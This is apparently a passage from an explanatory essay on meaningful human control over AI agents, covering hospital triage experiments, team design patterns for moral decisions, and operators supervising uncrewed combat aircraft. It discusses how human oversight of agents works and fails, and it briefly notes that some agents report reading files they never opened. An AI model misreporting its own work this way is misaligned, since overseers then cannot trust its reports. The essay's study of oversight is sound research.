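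Their evidence is also indirect. They report no new data and rely on people's own accounts of losing concentration and on research into other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings concern people who let AI do their work, so they are better evidence that delegation weakens skills than for the paper's stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who checked an agent's code closely every day might instead become a better reviewer.

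An experiment by Balepur and colleagues, cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, comes closer to the developer's situation. Coding agents helped people complete a first task, but those people understood the code less well. When they later had to extend it without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. They knew less about this particular program, though they had not necessarily become worse programmers. Knowing less about the program is enough to weaken a person's control, because the developer can't sensibly overrule a change to the refund code if she doesn't know how the code works.

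Only studies that follow the same people for months could show whether their general ability declines. Researchers would have plenty of people to study, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool. A good measure would be how many planted errors users catch, provided that the software removed any they missed before the errors reached customers. Experienced users' trust would look earned if they caught more of these errors while approving fewer actions by hand. If they caught fewer, Mitchell and colleagues would have the direct evidence that their argument now lacks.

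## Human control of machine teammates: hospital triage and combat aircraft

A doctor who misses an agent's mistake over the last intensive-care bed may be unable to correct it, whereas a developer who misses an error in the refund code can usually repay the customers later. Many people hold that machines should make decisions like the doctor's only under human control, but being present with a button to press may not give a person any control.

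Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control that deserves the name.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system did to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

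A system can meet both conditions without anyone watching it or approving its actions. A person who approves every action without understanding it does not satisfy the tracing condition.

A task that changes hands midway can fail both conditions even if each partner does its part well. Suppose a doctor deciding where patients should go is keeping the last intensive-care bed free because an ambulance crew has radioed that a badly injured child is ten minutes away. The waiting room fills up, so she hands the next few patients to an agent. The agent has their records but not the radio message, and it gives the bed to the first patient who qualifies. Its behaviour tracks the hospital's guidelines but not the most important reason, the child's arrival, because the doctor did not mention it when she handed over the task.

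The doctor meets the tracing condition only if she understood what the agent would do with the bed and knew that she would still be responsible for what it did. An investigator could easily find out that she switched the agent on, but that isn't enough to meet the condition. If she thought responsibility had passed to the developers, and they thought it was still hers, then nobody accepted it, even though several people were involved.

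The tracking condition also leaves open whose reasons count. The doctor wants to save the bed, the hospital wants her to follow its guidelines, and the next patient has reasons too. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, report that it is also unclear whether the reasons that count are those that actually move people or those that ought to. Because of this ambiguity, some philosophers would settle responsibility by tracing alone. Tracing would identify someone to answer for the lost bed, but it would not help a designer prevent the loss.

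### Supervision or teamwork

The usual way to keep a person in control of a machine is to make her its supervisor. She plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the result. In *Human control of AI systems* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo argue that supervision is poorly suited to current AI systems.

Even with older automation, a fixed division of work has led people to rely too much on the machine and lose awareness of what is happening. Operators of the US Patriot missile system, for example, lost track of the situation, which contributed to attacks on friendly forces. Supervisors also tend to look for technical faults and overlook legal and moral problems.

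Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks, add to these difficulties. They process more than a person can follow, and the same request can produce different behaviour on different occasions, so nobody can specify in advance what counts as normal behaviour or when to intervene. They also need people to write prompts and check answers throughout the work. Tsamados and his co-authors call stepping in after a fault "negative control" and contributing to the system's behaviour as it works "positive control". They conclude that control is better understood as something people and machines produce together than as the result of supervision alone.

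By their definition, a human–machine team must be able to change its members' tasks and roles as the work requires. They set four further requirements, adapted from a research agenda on cooperative AI, and each has a use in control:

- **Shared mental models** include the range of behaviour to expect from a teammate, so people can recognise when it has left that range.
- **Communication** about changes such as a malfunction or a tired operator lets the others adjust how much authority that member has.
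- **Commitment** gives people something to check an agent against. If it departs from what it committed to, this may reveal a fault or an attack.
- **Conventions** make behaviour familiar, so people can step in sooner. After many missions, a team may also know which conditions should automatically restrict what an agent does.

The argument is a reason to think that features that help a team perform can also help a person notice trouble, but there is less evidence that they do so in practice. Tsamados and colleagues acknowledge that research on teams has mostly been about performance, and they cite O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 experiments, nearly all of them laboratory simulations. They also expect established teams to be less prone to over-trust, which is doubtful. The people who searched with a robot on a leash were unaware of many of their adjustments, and users of Claude Code approved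 more actions automatically as they gained experience, though they also interrupted it more often.

Tsamados and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that systems built on foundation models could not identify their own limitations. That premise is now partly out of date. Claude Code stops to ask more often when a task is complex, but other agents still report reading files they never opened. Human–machine teams still need supervision, because someone must be able to stop the work. Tsamados and his co-authors accept that some tasks may allow so little error that people shouldn't use AI for them at all, even under human control.

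### Four ways to divide a moral decision

If control comes from the way a team works, the team's designers have to specify who does what when a moral choice arises. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) separate noticing that a situation is morally sensitive from deciding what to do about it. They describe four team design patterns, which are reusable plans for who does which part and when the work changes hands. In all four, the agent does the ordinary work.

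| Pattern | Who notices the moral choice | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | The person, who also supervises the work | The person | She may be too busy or too bored to notice |
| Supported decision | The person | The person, after the agent explains the situation | The explanation may bias her |
| Coactive decision | The agent, while the person does something else | Both together | She can't step in until the agent calls her |
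| Autonomous decision | The agent | The agent, using values that people gave it earlier | Nobody could build it in 2020 |

In the first pattern, the person takes over when a moral choice arises. For example, a robot might operate on a patient while a surgeon watches. If a complication forces a choice between finishing a risky step and ending the operation, the surgeon stops the robot, decides, and lets it continue. The robot must be able to pause at any moment, and the surgeon must see the choice coming early enough to step in. If she doesn't, the robot carries on and in effect makes a choice it wasn't designed to make.

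Suppose the patient said before the operation that he would rather not survive with severe disabilities. In the second pattern, when the surgeon stops the robot to treat the complication, the robot reminds her of this and explains how each option would affect his quality of life. In the third pattern, she may be working elsewhere in the hospital, so the robot also has to recognise that there is a choice to make, call her and bring her up to date, which may take longer than the patient has.

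### Deciding who gets a bed

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested three related designs in a simulated emergency department during a pandemic. The team had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, and there were too few beds. In the first, the agent only gave advice. In the second, the person and the agent divided the patients between them. In the third, the agent dealt with every patient by itself, using values the person had given it beforehand.

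Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked experienced ambulance nurses to try all three and interviewed them. The nurses found the task believable. They felt in control when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They hardly used the agent's explanations while working, though they called them useful afterwards.

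Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) then compared the designs more formally, in an experiment they ran in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds. The 21 participants had no medical training. Each first dealt with 16 patients alone, then with 16 more under each design in random order. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and care at home was unlimited. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had judged in advance which decisions would follow the ethical guidelines for each patient.

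The table compares each design with the participants' results when they worked alone.

| Measure | Agent advises | Person and agent divide patients | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the guidelines | More | More (the most of all) | No significant difference |
| Patients who survived | More | More | No significant difference |
| Moral burden that participants reported | No significant difference | No significant difference | Lower |
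| Control that participants reported | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Van den Bosch and his co-authors conclude that people could exercise more control with the first two designs. They base this on how well the decisions followed the guidelines, since the participants didn't report feeling more in control. Following guidelines is only an indirect sign of control. A participant who sends a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, to keep an intensive-care bed for someone worse, may be fully in control. Her decision still counts as a violation, because the nurse judged each patient separately and did not consider how many beds were left.

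The experiment has other limits. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement, though not the differences between the three designs. The researchers also tried to measure whether decisions matched the participants' moral values, but the scores were close to zero in every condition. They think their short questionnaire about age, sex, marital status and profession was a poor way to find out what people value.

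Participants in the third design had supplied the agent's values themselves, yet they felt a lower moral burden for its decisions, and several said that they felt less involved. This should concern anyone who relies on tracing. Van den Bosch and colleagues infer that instructions given beforehand contribute little to meaningful control. The worse results may also have come from the agent's simple method, which couldn't reserve a bed for a patient who had yet to arrive. Better software might have saved more patients without making the participants feel any more responsible for them.

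### Who notices that a choice is moral

In the second design, a person can make the moral decisions only if someone or something recognises them. The agent in the 2025 study used this score:

score = severity + (fitness + age + profession + sex + marital status) / 5

Severity is scored from 1 to 3, and each of the other items from −1 to +1, depending on the guidelines and what the participant has said about her values. Patients who score at least 3 go to intensive care, those who score at least 2 but below 3 go to the ward, and the rest go home. The agent alerts the person if a bed shortage forces it to give a patient less care than the score warrants. It also hands over to the person any patients whose scores are within 0.5 of each other.

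Suppose a woman has severe symptoms, her sex and marital status each count as −1, and the other three items cancel out. Her score is 3 − 2/5 = 2.6, so the agent sends her to the ward. She would have gone to intensive care if her sex and marital status had not counted against her. If there are enough beds and nobody else has a similar score, the agent doesn't alert anyone. Its rule detects shortages and near ties, so it misses the moral choice in her case, which someone made when deciding what the score should include.

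Designers can also try to predict which decisions people will regard as moral ones. Verhagen and her co-authors tried this in a simulated fire, with a counterpart to the triage agent. They drew on a survey in which 54 people rated how morally sensitive various decisions were, such as whether to send firefighters to rescue someone. Features suggested by expert firefighters, such as the temperature and the number of victims, predicted the ratings. During a rescue, the agent made the decisions it predicted to be less sensitive and left the others to the person, who could take over any decision.

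In an experiment, 72 people worked with one version of this agent that kept more decisions and one that kept fewer. They trusted the morals of the version that kept fewer more, and reported more meaningful control over it. Verhagen and colleagues also varied the agent's explanations. People took decisions back more often when the agent described the possible consequences, especially in sensitive situations. Perhaps a moral choice is easier to recognise when one can see who might get hurt. A prediction based on many people's ratings can still miss a case that the person working with the agent would find troubling.

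People also miss moral problems. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis from Radboud University, participants in a pandemic triage task worked with an adviser that was sometimes biased and gave no explanations, and they failed to correct for the bias. It therefore seems safest to let either partner transfer a decision to the person. The agent should hand over the choices it recognises as moral problems, and the person should be able to take over any other. In the act-or-ask game, she could not do this once the agent had chosen to act.

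### A wingman that surprises its pilot

Nobody has time to discuss a handover when two aircraft are flying towards each other. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. An agent can fly the jet while a person commands it from another aircraft or from the ground. In September 2026 a test pilot described in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and strategy, how one keystroke had changed the job from flying an aircraft to something like handling a dog.

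Pilots learn to treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction. This makes sense for ordinary software, which should do only what its programmers specified. But an agent's behaviour can be unexpected and still correct, because it may find a workable solution that nobody had thought of. An operator who overrides everything she doesn't understand loses these solutions, though she may cause a collision if she lets every surprise pass.

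When the agent software first flew one of these aircraft, its task was to hold a set altitude and speed and stay inside an area on the map. Working out which way to turn would be easy for a human pilot or an ordinary autopilot, but the agent made an inappropriate turn. The test pilot ordered the aircraft onto a heading planned in advance to reduce the risk of a collision. Operators in combat will have to judge such turns without the experts the test team had on call.

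The pilot therefore proposes an "agent manual" that would teach people to supervise agents on any type of aircraft. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, because agents may struggle with tasks that people find easy. For example, if one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human pilot goes around it, but an agent trained on rectangular areas may start cutting across it to cover more ground. Because the aircraft share core software, one manual could pass on what operators learn about this behaviour, without anyone having to amend the manual for each type of aircraft.

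The manual would also express risk as a probability and allow for how much attention the operator can spare. A simple rule for such a manual might look like this. Let p be the probability that a surprising action is a mistake, L the harm if a mistake continues, and G the benefit lost by overriding a correct action. The operator should override if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

Suppose one surprising turn in five is a mistake. With friendly aircraft nearby, the loss from a mistaken turn (L) might be 100 and the gain from a sound one (G) only 5. The pilot compares an expected loss of 20 with an expected gain of 4 and overrides the agent. If the sky is clear and the turn might draw an enemy away from her, L might be 10 and G 20, so she compares 2 with 16 and lets the agent continue.

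These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. The share of mistakes in test flights may not hold in combat, where an enemy tries to create situations the agent has never met. The operator may also have no time to judge. If she takes ten seconds to understand a turn and a collision is five seconds away, she needs a default response, as the test pilot had with the planned heading.

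An operator can have meaningful control of an aircraft that surprises her, because tracking requires the aircraft to respond to her reasons, and it can do so in ways she didn't foresee. This can be reconciled with the NATO group's condition that people can predict the system if she can predict the limits of the aircraft's behaviour, for instance that it will stay inside its area, keep its distance from friendly aircraft and never choose a target. She can then treat a breach of those limits as a fault and judge other surprises by their results.

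### Human judgement and the use of force

The test pilot expects that agents may one day control these aircraft from engine start to the return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

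According to the pilot, the directive covers Collaborative Combat Aircraft but doesn't explain how to tell a clever agent from a broken one. The pilot would leave the directive as it is, because a policy for all autonomous weapons is the wrong place for details about one kind of software. Air Combat Command, which prepares the Air Force's fighters for combat, has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the new aircraft. The pilot, who reviewed them, still finds the same gap in existing guidance.

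Leaving targets and weapons to people is a clear rule, but it doesn't leave every moral choice to them. The agent's route affects what the operator sees and how long she has to decide. If the agent takes a short cut and arrives with a vehicle in view and an enemy missile on the way, she still chooses whether to fire, but she has perhaps ten seconds to find out who is in the vehicle. The rule doesn't cover the agent's earlier choice of route, which left her so little time.

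### Who takes the blame

If she fires and kills civilians, investigators will probably examine her actions first. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls someone in her position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who had little control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Tsamados and colleagues cite the same accidents as cases in which operators couldn't work out what had failed or respond effectively.

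The first team design pattern carries this risk because it relies on the person to notice a moral choice in time. Van der Waa and colleagues warn that she may become an "ethical scapegoat" if designers apply the pattern wrongly. The agent manual could have the same effect. An operator could get the blame for losing an aircraft if she overrode a good manoeuvre, or for a collision if she allowed a bad one. The test pilot wants the manual to specify what operators are responsible for as conditions change. That would protect them only if the manual also specified when they have too little time or information to be responsible.

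Calling people and machines a team may make matters worse. Shneiderman feared that it would mislead users about what a machine can do. It also suggests that team members share responsibility. An agent can't be punished or make amends, so any responsibility that people assign to it either disappears or falls on someone else. The nurses who felt less responsible for delayed consequences show that people can easily give up part of their own share. If supervising agents also weakens people's skills, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, operators may be held responsible for systems they are less and less able to correct.

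One reply is that human control should cover the whole life of a system, with the operator as only one of the people who exercise it. Van Diggelen (2019), in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control over AI based systems*, lists policy, training, and the design of interfaces and organisations among the ways to influence a system. Van der Waa and colleagues report the NATO group's view that people may exercise control seconds before an event, or months before it when they design the system. Suppose an aircraft cuts the corner of its patrol area and hits another aircraft. Developers chose the areas it trained on, commanders chose the mission, and instructors decided what the operator learned about agents. An investigator who examined all these decisions would be less likely to attribute the collision only to the operator, who had five seconds to react.

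But if everyone controls a small part, nobody may be responsible for the whole. A 2025 paper by Van den Bosch and his co-authors collects requirements from earlier work that make this harder to excuse. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the technology and have enough information to check its actions in context. Developers must test it thoroughly, and operators must have proper training. What the system does must also be explicitly linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For the combat aircraft, one named person could take formal responsibility for the estimate that one surprising turn in five is a mistake, and another for the decision to rely on that estimate on a particular mission. The operator would then be responsible for how she used the estimate, but not for its accuracy.

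People can still disagree about what counts as enough information or proper training under these requirements. In the triage experiment, the agent with instructions given beforehand did worse than the teams in which people took part throughout, which is a reason not to rely on early decisions alone. But early decisions are sometimes the only option. When a conventional uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of actions that people have approved, whereas an agent may work out its own response. The operator can't override the agent without a radio link, so people have to decide before take-off what it may do if contact is lost, including whether it may continue the mission.
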